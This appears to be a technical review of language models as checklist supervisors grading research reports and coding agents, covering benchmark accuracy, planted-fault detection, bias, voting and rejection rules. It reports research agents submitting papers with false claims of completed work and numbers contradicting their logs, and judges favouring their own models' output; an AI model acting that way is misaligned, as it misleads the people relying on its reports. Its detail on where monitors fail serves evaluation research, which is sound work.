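| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (a small OpenAI model from 2025) | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (a small Meta model from 2024) | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| *People, average of the two groups* | 94.5% | 90.5% |

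The comparison with people is inexact. Where the two groups agreed, the benchmark treated their shared verdict as the right answer, so it could not detect mistakes that both groups made and would have marked down a judge that got those cases right. The average also hides a gap between the groups on coding, where the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%. The best judge beat the internal group but trailed the hired annotators by more than five points.

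Accuracy also depended on the kind of item. The next table compares the median of the 18 judges with the two strongest.

| Category | Median judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: format | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Research: dates and numbers | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| Research: facts | 89% | 94% | 91% |
| Research: logic | 87% | 96% | 86% |
| Coding: the requested outcome | 81% | 85% | 86% |
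| Coding: planning | 81% | 84% | 93% |
| Coding: tool use | 76% | 90% | 90% |
| Coding: system and project rules | 76% | 87% | 89% |

Most judges scored lower on facts and logic than on format, and tool use was one of their two weakest categories. The best judges did not always follow this pattern. Logic was Gemini 3.1 Pro's best category on research reports, and tool use was its best on coding. A developer therefore needs to check the chosen model's score in each category. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83% on coding overall but only 72% on tool use, which would matter for a supervisor that reviews tool calls.

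When grading research reports, the judges received only the question and the report, with no sources to check facts against. Items about facts therefore tested only whether the report contained a particular fact. The 94.7% applies to items like "The report says that the 40-firm trial had no comparison group", but not to items like "Every sentence about a change in output cites a page that gives a measurement of output", which a judge can check only by reading the cited pages.

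Even a low error rate adds up over a long checklist. Suppose a judge gets 5.3% of its verdicts wrong and its mistakes are independent. On a 25-item checklist, it would average 1.3 mistakes per report and grade only about one report in four without a mistake (0.947²⁵ ≈ 0.26). Most of those mistakes would barely change a weighted total, but one can determine whether a rejection rule rejects the report.

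A judge's "not satisfied" verdicts also become less reliable as the worker improves. Suppose a judge is as accurate as the best one in RuVerBench, right 95% of the time on satisfied and unsatisfied items alike, and the worker satisfies 95% of its items. Out of 1,000 items, the judge correctly flags about 48 of the 50 that the worker missed and wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 that the worker satisfied, so half of its "not satisfied" verdicts are wrong. The problem was much smaller in RuVerBench, where 61% of the research items were unsatisfied.

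### Faults that no item names

*Time to REFLECT* tested whether judges notice a fault without being told what to look for. The team took trajectories and reports from research agents and had a language model insert one fault into each, leaving everything else unchanged. Two people with graduate-level training in language processing confirmed that the edited version had the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit introduced no other major problem. The resulting 472 pairs cover 17 types of fault.

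The faults vary widely in severity. In one report, "selenate" became "selenite", a different selenium compound, which made a statement about fertilizing crops false. In another, two citation numbers were swapped. In a third, "admits" became "admit", a grammatical error. In a trajectory about the search for dark matter, the agent originally moved on to a second experiment, but in the edited version it searched again for the one it had already covered.

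Fourteen judges scored the two versions separately on general qualities, such as coherence and factual accuracy, and the team averaged the ratings. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the results for five judges, with their balanced accuracy in RuVerBench for comparison.

| Judge | Faults in reasoning | Faults in tool use | Faults in reports | RuVerBench, research reports |
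|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% | 94.7% |

The best results were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. Some faults were much easier to detect than others. When the agent had picked the wrong tool, GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in 10 of 11 pairs. When a claim had no support in what the agent had retrieved, or cited a source that did not support it, the best judge reached only 52%. The false sentence about the software company is of this second kind.

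### How both results can hold

The gap must come from what the judges had to do in each test, not from weaker models, because four of the judges took both tests. Those four ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of them on named items but the least likely to mark down a report with a planted fault.

A checklist item specifies what the judge should look for. To decide whether the four-day-week report says that the 40-firm trial had no comparison group, a judge only has to search for that statement. Peng and colleagues had also removed ambiguous items, so nearly every question had a defensible answer. In the planted-fault test, the judge had to find the problem among thousands of words, then decide that it mattered enough to change a rating. The judge would grade each report separately, so in the four-day-week case it would have to give the report with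 the false sentence a lower mark for factual accuracy than it would give an otherwise identical report without that sentence.

The second task is even harder because a tie counts as a failure. On trajectories, the judge rates four qualities from 1 to 5, so the average can take only 17 values, and a small edit often won't change it. Qwen3-32B, an older open model, failed all 140 reasoning pairs. It almost certainly gave both versions the same score nearly every time, since random guessing would sometimes have favoured the original.

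Because ties count as failures, a result below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance. If a share t of the pairs are ties and the judge guesses on the rest, it succeeds in (1 − t)/2 of all pairs. With 40% ties, guessing would give 30%, well below a judge's score of 45.7%. The paper doesn't separate ties from pairs in which the judge preferred the faulty version, so readers can't tell how each judge compared with chance.

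This also makes the ranking of judges hard to interpret. A judge that gave random scores with many decimal places would almost never produce a tie, so it would succeed on about half the pairs and beat every real judge on reasoning and on reports. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro may come from scores that vary more, whether or not the variation reflects quality.

Some ties are reasonable, such as when a supervisor gives a long report the same mark with "admit" as with "admits". The selenium error, however, should affect the mark because a reader could act on it.

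For a developer, accuracy on named items is the better guide to faults that the checklist anticipates, while the planted-fault results are closer to what happens when a report has a fault that no checklist item covers. Looking at one step or passage at a time raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to between 55% and 57%, with ties still counting as failures. Neither study tested a planted fault together with an item that names it, which is the combination that would matter most for a checklist supervisor.

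The percentages are also likely out of date. Peng and colleagues ran the closed models in April and May 2026, and the newest judges in the planted-fault test are from the same generation. Stronger models released since then would probably do better on both tests, though a better model would not by itself remove ties from a coarse scale.

### Ranking whole reports

Benchmarks often only rank reports against each other, and judges can do this correctly without catching every fault. Liu and colleagues tested 19 models as judges on groups of two, three or four reports about the same question. They kept the lengths within each group to within 10% of each other so that judges would not rely on length, and left out groups with large gaps in quality, which would have been too easy to rank.

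| Task | Groups | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two | 160 | 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Pick the best of three | 138 | 33% | 91% | 60% |
| Put three in order | 138 | 17% | 70% | 47% |
| Pick the best of four | 33 | 25% | 81% | 58% |
| Put four in order | 33 | 4% | 31% | 33% |

GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model at picking the better of two reports, but its accuracy fell to 60% when it had to pick the best of three. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate with three reports than with two. A judge's accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well it would choose among several drafts. Both models date from 2025, and the others in the study are no newer.

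These figures measure agreement with other models as much as with people, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-mini produced the order that was treated as correct. Human reviewers removed only the groups where they completely disagreed with that order. Gemini 2.5 Flash is closely related to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it may have benefited from similar preferences.

The same study provides direct evidence that ties lower accuracy. When the models scored each report separately, their accuracy on pairs fell by 24.8 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-V3's fell from 80% to 51%. The scores bunched at a few round numbers, most often 80 and 85, so reports of clearly different quality often tied.

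Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, used experts' scores as the standard instead. One test set has 200 Chinese reports from *DeepResearch Bench*. The other has 640 new reports in Chinese and English, kept as Word documents with their original tables and figures. For every pair of reports on the same question, they checked whether the judge's scores put the two in the same order as the experts' scores.

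Giving the judges criteria raised their average agreement with the experts from 54.8% to 70.8% on the *DeepResearch Bench* pairs, but only from 41.8% to 47.9% on the new reports. They also had to recognise when the experts had scored two reports equally, so guessing would not produce 50% agreement here either. The judges included GPT-5.2, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6, as well as older models such as GPT-4o-mini.

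Three of them also took part in RuVerBench, which allows another comparison.

| Judge | Named items, Peng and colleagues | *DeepResearch Bench* pairs, Chen and colleagues | New reports, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 72.0% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 91.5% | 70.7% | 56.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.2% | 72.0% | 57.1% |

In the last two columns, judges used criteria to score each report as a whole, and the team compared those scores with experts' overall opinions. A judge can decide every item correctly and still disagree with an expert who cares about something the criteria leave out.

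Individual scores can also be far off. One user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method of sending data that Anthropic had recently released. The report, about 14,000 tokens long, mostly described an older streaming feature with a similar purpose. Qwen3-Max, a model from Alibaba, gave it 8.85 out of 10, while the human score was 5.37. A checklist item on whether the report explained Streamable HTTP would at least have directed the judge to the problem.

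### How much experts agree with the judge, and with each other

Experts disagree with each other, so a judge's low agreement with them doesn't always mean the judge is wrong. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) examined this with reports on computer science. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged four measures to score each report: the share of required points it covered, the share of its paragraphs that were relevant, and two measures of its citations.

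Five experts ranked three reports for each of 200 questions by their own preference, with ties allowed. Two experts ranked each set, which gave 600 pairs of reports to compare. The judge agreed with the experts' preferences in 51.6% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 55.0%. On pairs where both experts agreed, the judge matched them 62.4% of the time. Each pair could end in a win for either report or a tie, so random answers would match about a third of the time if the three outcomes were equally common.

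A supervisor is unlikely to predict experts' preferences much better than another expert can. The team repeated the grading with newer judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1), and agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. Those models are no longer new, but a better judge can't remove the experts' disagreements about what makes a report good. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

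The judge agreed more closely with the experts when results were averaged across reports. Its ranking of the six research systems had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.25 for individual reports (1 would be a perfect match). Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend using people's overall preferences to test whether a judge can rank systems, but not to test its verdicts on single reports or single measures.

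To test individual measures, the team asked experts the same questions as the judge. On the same claims, the judge and experts agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim's citations fully supported it, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported its claim. The judge was usually more lenient than the experts. Leniency is more worrying than strictness in a supervisor that decides whether a report can go out, because it produces false passes.

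The verdicts also depend on exactly what the judge is asked. *DeepResearch Bench* has its judge consider each citation alone. By that test, only 56% to 58% of the citations in reports from DualGraph, the research agent in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, supported their claims. In a sample of 20 cases, the figure was 90.5% when the judge considered all of a claim's citations together. Many of the "not support" verdicts may have been correct about the individual citation, but a developer who took them to mean that the claims were unsupported would still have misjudged the report.

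The judge may also agree less often with experts who know the subject very well. It matched experts' preferences on 65% of pairs when the questions were in or near their field, but on only 57% when the experts had written the questions themselves about topics they knew intimately. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can stand in for a general researcher but not for a specialist. This is plausible, but the figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, so a gap of this size could easily be chance.

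### Blind labels and second opinions

An easier way to test a judge is to show people its verdict and reason and ask whether both seem reasonable. This gives the judge an advantage. In a follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, for example, experts who had disagreed with the judge about whether part of a report was relevant saw the judge's reason. They could then keep their original answer, switch to the judge's, or accept the judge's as a matter of opinion. They kept their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Experts who knew the topic less well switched to the judge's answer more often.

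Suppose a judge and an expert disagree on 20% of verdicts when they work independently. If the expert then reads the judge's reasons and rejects only 16% of those disputed verdicts, that is just 3.2% of all verdicts. The same judge would have 80% agreement in a blind test and 96.8% approval in a review of its reasons. Some of the difference comes from cases where the judge was right and its reason showed the expert something they had missed. But an expert can also accept a wrong verdict because the reason is well written, and the approval rate counts both cases the same way.

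Developers who want to measure their own supervisor's accuracy should have people label items before they see its verdicts, as Peng and colleagues did. It took that team about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case, to label each case twice independently and recheck disagreements.

The difficult part is finding enough unsatisfied items. If a worker satisfies 95% of its checklist, a sample of 200 items contains only about ten unsatisfied ones. If the supervisor catches nine of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. With 100 unsatisfied items and a detection rate of 90%, the uncertainty falls to about six percentage points either way, but finding that many would require labelling about 2,000 items, which would take about 400 hours at the same pace.

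Developers can get around this by planting faults, as Han and colleagues did for their claim checker. A developer can take reports that satisfy an item, edit each so that it no longer does, and have a person confirm the change. The edited reports supply the unsatisfied cases, and the originals show how often the supervisor raises a false alarm. The edits need to resemble the worker's real mistakes. For the four-day-week supervisor, replacing a measurement of output with a staff survey would be a much better test than changing 2% to 20%.

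## Why verdicts go wrong and which procedures reduce the errors

A developer can use a supervisor's error rate to decide how far to trust it, but needs to know what causes the errors to reduce them. If the supervisor passes checklist items that a report only partly meets, the checklist may need rewriting. If it favours work by its own model family, the developer needs a different supervisor.

### Four kinds of wrong verdict

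The largest collection of wrong verdicts comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a small model to answer medical and science questions and used a judge's checklist score as the reward. Each time the judge newly credited an item, three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same item. The team counted the credit as wrong if all three rejected it, which happened 53,447 times. GPT-5.4 then explained each wrong verdict in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three groups.

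The table illustrates the groups with sentences that might appear in a report on the four-day week. It also includes a fourth error, which this collection could not contain because the collection covers only false passes.

| Error | Share of wrong credits | Item | What the report says | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met item | 36.0% | The report says what each trial measured and for how long. | All three measures, but the length of only one trial | Satisfied |
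| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The report says that the 40-firm trial had no comparison group. | "Revenue per employee rose 2% after the firms changed their hours." | Satisfied |
| Match at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | The report gives a measurement of output for each trial. | "At the software company, 71% of staff felt more productive." | Satisfied |
| Added requirement | Not covered | The report gives the council trial's result for cases closed. | "Staff closed as many cases per week as before." | Not satisfied |

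In the second row, the supervisor inferred from a before-and-after figure that there was no comparison group, but the report never states this weakness. In the last row, the supervisor required the number of cases, which isn't part of the checklist item.

Most partly met items (32.9% of all the wrong credits) required two things, but the answer contained only one. Incomplete lists were rare. In the second group, the judge had inferred about half of the claims, and the rest lacked a required reason, contrast or qualification. In the third group, the judge usually checked only that the answer was on the right topic.

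The judge's prompt already included an instruction to pass an item only if the answer met every part of it, but this didn't prevent the most common mistake. Splitting a compound item is therefore safer than telling the supervisor to read it carefully.

GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges used in training, gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or as training went on. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes, but fewer of them. This evidence is limited because the answers were much shorter than research reports, and language models decided which verdicts were wrong and why.

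Peng and colleagues inspected errors by leading judges and found that the judges passed partly met items and added requirements of their own. One item required all the information in a report to date from 2019 to 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it because the report stated that period, although some of the evidence was older. Claude Opus 4.7 added a requirement when grading a report that described a filter for copied code. It marked the item as failed because the report didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. In a coding case, an item required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro substituted its own rule and passed English output because the user had written in English.

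Some judges tend to be too lenient or too strict, but the direction can change with the material. On research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often accepted near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps.

These three judges' errors overlapped little, on average 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. Together with the stable mix that Mahmoud's team found, this suggests that judges make similar kinds of mistakes but on different items, so one judge may catch another's.

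### Presentation, order and authorship

Other errors come from features that no checklist item mentions. Liu and colleagues examined 52 cases in which at least two of three judges (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025) ranked research reports wrongly. They then had a language model classify every wrong judgment the judges made.

| Reason for the wrong judgment | 52 cases, classified by people | All wrong judgments, classified by a model |
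|---|---|---|
| The judge used criteria that differed from the benchmark's checklist | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| The judge got a fact wrong | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| The judge overlooked missing or invented sources | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| The judge mistook structure or length for quality | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Other, mainly judgments with no reasoning | 13.5% | 12.1% |

The judges did not see the checklist, which largely explains the first row. One question was whether small models learn better through reinforcement learning or through distillation, in which they train on a larger model's outputs. The checklist gave the most weight to explaining why distillation works better. All three judges preferred a report that barely covered this, partly because it had newer sources and more specific test results. A supervisor that sees the checklist should make this mistake much less often.

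A checklist gives less protection against the next three errors, although each accounts for only four cases (7.7%). In one case, two judges dismissed a film's real box-office record as fabricated. Qwen3-235B had misread a Chinese unit meaning 100 million as a billion, and it didn't object when the other report gave the same figure. In another case, a report made precise claims, such as a "60.82% power reduction", without any references. Gemini 2.5 Flash noted that the citations might not be real but still preferred that report for being specific. A supervisor grading the four-day-week report could be misled by the software company's 71% in the same way, because a precise figure looks like evidence regardless of what it measures.

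DeepSeek-V3 was the judge most influenced by structure. It chose one report for its diagrams, code samples and clear headings, although that report took its performance figures from a single blog and the competing report cited the official specification. The benchmark is a poor test of length bias because its reports are similar in length. The link between length and score in *ResearchRubrics* doesn't establish whether judges favor longer reports either.

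Order has a clearer effect. When Liu's team shuffled the reports in a comparison, the judges' accuracy changed by up to 7 percentage points. Grading one report at a time avoids that problem, but the order of the criteria can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that scored several qualities of a story or news summary in a single prompt. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality, the score depended on where the quality appeared in the list. The largest shift was 0.80 points, for the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

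Those were graded scores, and a yes/no verdict may be more stable because a small shift changes it only when the judge is near the line between yes and no. A developer can check this by running the same checklist with its items in several orders and counting how many verdicts change.

A judge may also favour its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on coding and instruction-following items for which a program can determine the correct verdict. When work failed an item, judges could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the work was their own. At that rate, a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failed items would wrongly pass more than 30% of its own. On HealthBench, where the items leave more room for judgment, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

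Judge models prefer familiar writing and also tend to favour output from related models, which is a reason to choose a supervisor from a different model family than the worker. Giving the grader a separate context window, as Anthropic does, would not remove the preference for familiar writing.

### Smaller pieces and named qualities

*Time to REFLECT* used its planted faults to compare several ways of judging. The judge saw each trajectory or report either whole or one step or passage at a time. It gave either a single overall score or separate scores for named qualities, which for trajectories were logical coherence, agreement with the evidence, specific detail and synthesis. The table covers three of the four judges tested and shows how often each scored the original above the faulty version.

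| Judge and material | Whole, overall score | Whole, named qualities | Pieces, overall score | Pieces, named qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning in trajectories | 22.9% | 37.1% | 56.4% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning in trajectories | 25.0% | 24.1% | 55.7% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning in trajectories | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.3% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.4, reports | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
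| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reports | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |

Judging smaller pieces helped every judge on both reports and trajectories, by 3 to 34 points. Scoring named qualities separately helped every judge on reports, by 4 to 34 points. On trajectories, it helped only GPT-5.4, and only when that model judged the whole trajectory. Qwen3-32B lost 13 points when it had to score several qualities for each step. According to the paper, a weak judge already struggles to follow a long trajectory, so separating and calibrating several scores adds noise.

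Some of these gains may come from having fewer ties, since ties counted as failures. More separate scores make ties less likely, and random guessing with no ties would succeed half the time. The best results in the table are only 5 to 7 points above that. Fewer ties probably don't explain all of the gains, though, because named qualities also allow more possible scores on trajectories, where they mostly didn't help.

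GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at spotting repeated searches and missing evidence when they judged one piece at a time, but better at spotting shallow reflection and drift from the topic when they judged the whole. An agent that reflects shallowly summarises its results without identifying what is still missing, which may look reasonable at any single step.

In the four-day-week report, a supervisor that reads the sentence about the software company next to the response at step 5 has a good chance of noticing that the company never measured output. But if the report gradually turned from output to staff wellbeing, each paragraph could be accurate and well cited, and only a supervisor that read the whole report would notice that it had stopped answering the question. A sensible design would have the supervisor check individual claims passage by passage, then read the full report once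 for items about coverage, relevance and coherence. *Time to REFLECT* compared passage-by-passage and full-report reading but didn't test them together.

The paper also tested whether judges did better when told to write out their reasoning. The instruction increased the benefit of named qualities mainly for stronger judges grading reports, and results on trajectories were mixed. Among the closed models, the most accurate settings combined written reasoning with a side-by-side comparison of the two versions, and these were also among the more expensive. Many current models already reason before they answer, so the instruction may now add less.

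### One item per call

A developer can also divide the checklist across several calls, but the supervisor then has to read the report in every call instead of once. With a 25-item checklist and one item per call, it reads about 178,000 tokens for a 7,100-token report and more than 1.2 million for a 49,400-token coding trajectory.

Peng and colleagues tested how batching affects accuracy, using six models and a fifth of their benchmark. For four of the models, the table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, relative to grading one item per call.

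| Judge | Reports, 2 items | Reports, 3 items | Reports, 4 items | Trajectories, 2 items | Trajectories, 3 items | Trajectories, 4 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 |

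Judging four items at once lowered these judges' accuracy on reports by less than 2 points. Batches of three appear worse, but the difference is probably noise, because there is no obvious reason why three items should be harder than four. On trajectories, all six models lost accuracy once a call contained four or five items. The evidence for each item may be in a different tool call, edit or repair, and the judge has to find all of it in the same long record.

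The size of the loss on trajectories is very uncertain. Only about 29 of the coding cases in this test are unsatisfied, but they carry half the weight in balanced accuracy, so a few changed verdicts can move the score by many points. The direction of the change is much more reliable because it was the same for every model.

Batching seems to work well for short answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges with medical experts, grading each item separately changed agreement by less than 1.5 points. A research supervisor can therefore reasonably grade the report in small batches of items to save compute, but it should decide items about tool calls one at a time.

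### Asking the same judge again

A language model can give different verdicts on the same item from one run to the next. The usual remedy is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. In the RuVerBench tests, three votes improved accuracy over a single vote by at most 0.9 points on reports and 3.3 points on trajectories. Five votes improved it by at most 1.1 and 4.3 points. More than five votes added little, and GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points less accurate on trajectories with nine votes than with one.

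Peng and colleagues explain why with a standard formula. Let p be the probability that one call gives the right verdict on a particular item. If the calls are independent and k is odd, the probability that the majority of k calls is right is

P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k calls are right. The result depends on whether p is above or below one half.

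| Chance that one call is right | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

If the four-day-week supervisor correctly classifies the council's case figures as a measurement of output in most runs, a majority vote across runs will remove most of its occasional errors. But if it wrongly classifies the software company's staff survey as a measurement of output in most runs, voting makes the wrong verdict even more likely, because the occasional correct answer is outvoted.

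GPT-OSS-120B shows the same pattern in real data. On about 20% of the coding cases, most of its nine verdicts were wrong. A single call got those cases right 10.5% of the time, a majority of five 4.4%, and a majority of nine never. The last figure is zero by definition, because the team grouped the cases by whether most of the nine calls were right, but the drop from 10.5% to 4.4% shows that when a model makes a consistent mistake, majority voting makes the final verdict more likely to repeat it.

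The small gains on reports suggest that most of the remaining errors there are consistent. Three votes may still be worth taking on an item that can cause a report to be sent back, but correcting consistent errors requires changing the item, the evidence or the judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found no general benefit from voting when they graded chatbot conversations. Three or five votes raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. The researchers ran each setup only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

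### Panels of different models

A mixed panel looks promising because a different model may not share the first one's consistent errors, and the overlap in errors was only 16.1%. If that figure means that both judges were wrong on 16.1% of the items that at least one of the two got wrong, their errors coincided roughly four times as often as chance would predict. The three judges had balanced error rates of about 5% to 9%, so independent errors would overlap by only about 4%. The extra overlap is presumably because some items are hard for every model.

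Based on the same figures, a majority vote of the three judges would be wrong on roughly 2% to 6% of items, depending on how often all three made the same mistake. The best single judge was wrong on about 5%, so the panel could more than halve the errors or slightly increase them. Peng's team tested repeated votes by one model but not a panel of different models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided only as much information as two to three independent votes. Adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. The judges decided how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one implies the other, which resembles deciding whether a report satisfies a checklist item. Each pair had labels from 100 people.

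A standard statistical formula shows why the benefit of adding judges levels off. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, averaging n judges is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With r at 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 2.5. Giving some judges more weight doesn't solve this, because the missing information isn't in any of their votes.

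Direct tests of panels have been disappointing so far. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well their three strong judges agreed with experts on about 3,200 items in medicine and a similar number in science, using macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The panel scored 80.5 in medicine, where its members individually scored 79.7 to 80.9, and 80.3 in science, where they scored 79.4 to 81.3. However, the panel marked an item as failed only if all three judges failed it, so one lenient judge could pass an item that the other two had correctly rejected. A majority vote might have done better.

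Rao and Callison-Burch did use a majority vote. Their panel of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B matched the reference labels on 57.1% of 480 decisions about chatbot conversations, while Gemini 3 Flash alone matched 60.4%. This is weak evidence against panels in general, because the other two members were much less accurate, at 51.0% and 19.4%, and could outvote Gemini. It does show that combining different models doesn't make up for inaccurate members. Neither study tested the most promising case, a majority vote among equally strong judges grading research reports.

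There is a better case for using panels to reduce bias. Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-235B made more than 80% of the factual mistakes and DeepSeek-V3 made about 80% of the errors about structure, so the other judges could have outvoted the one at fault. However, all three judges used the wrong criteria at about the same rate, and all three overlooked bad sources. A panel would not correct those errors, but a checklist and access to the cited pages might.

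Disagreements between judges can also be useful without a vote. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend that people review the disputed items. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 both grade every item on a research report, with the error rates and overlap from RuVerBench. They would disagree on about 10% of items, so a person would have to decide two or three items per report for a 25-item checklist. Both judges would make the same mistake on about 2% of items, and those errors would go unnoticed. With either judge alone, 5% to 8% of items would have unnoticed errors.

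## Rejection rules, strict prompts and rounds of revision

A wrong verdict on one checklist item usually moves a weighted score by a few points, but if the item carries a rejection rule, that verdict determines whether the report can go out. A developer who adds such rules needs to know how often they will reject good reports and how the worker will respond to a rejection.

### Rules that override the score

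Some rules reject a report for a specific fault, such as an invented citation. Others reject a report that fails any checklist item marked as must-pass. A developer can also set a minimum total score. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, accepts a draft once it earns 90% of the available marks.

If the supervisor rejects any report that has a named fault or fails a must-pass item, minor merits can't make up for a serious fault. Ten easy extra items raised Report A's score to 0.80 despite its false claim about output. Under a rule against unsupported claims about output, the supervisor would return that report whatever its score.

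Some faults also make the rest of a report hard to trust. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, mostly from US national laboratories. Scientists proposed the research directions and set the conditions for success. A separate integrity checklist covers faults such as reporting numbers that don't match the logs. A paper that fails any item on this checklist is invalid, however good its science.

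| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers that passed at least 90% of the items | Papers that passed all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 87% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 60% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 60% | 40% |
| The other six | 54% to 67% | 0% | 0% |

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity rule. The most common reasons were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and false claims of completed work (68). Claude Opus 5.5 passed more items than GPT-5.6-Sol, but fewer of its papers passed every item, so the rule reversed their ranking. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so self-preference may explain part of its lead.

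No paper passed every item on both checklists. This result is clear for someone deciding whether to publish, but it can't be used to rank the agents, so Lee and colleagues also report the share of items passed.

### What a long list of must-pass items costs

Suppose a sound report satisfies all n must-pass items, and the supervisor judges each one correctly with probability a. If its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects the report is

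1 − aⁿ

| Must-pass items | Sound reports rejected at 95% accuracy | Sound reports rejected at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |

The best judge in RuVerBench was about 95% accurate on research reports. If a report had to pass all 20 items on a checklist, a judge with that accuracy would send back almost two-thirds of the reports that had no faults.

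Real errors are not independent. If they cluster in the same reports, perhaps because some reports are long and confusing, the supervisor rejects fewer sound reports than it would if they were independent. In the extreme case, it gets all 20 items wrong on a few reports and none wrong on the rest, and it rejects only 5% of sound reports at 95% accuracy, or 1% at 99%. If it instead always misjudges one badly worded item and never misjudges the other 19, its average accuracy is still 95%, but it rejects every sound report. A developer should therefore check each must-pass item's failure rate separately. An item that fails far more often than the others may be badly worded.

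The value of a rejection also depends on what share of reports are defective. If 10 of 100 reports are defective, a gate (a set of rejection rules) that catches 80% of defective reports and rejects 18% of sound ones would reject 8 defective reports and about 16 sound ones.

| | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 defective reports | 8 | 2 |
| 90 sound reports | 16 | 74 |

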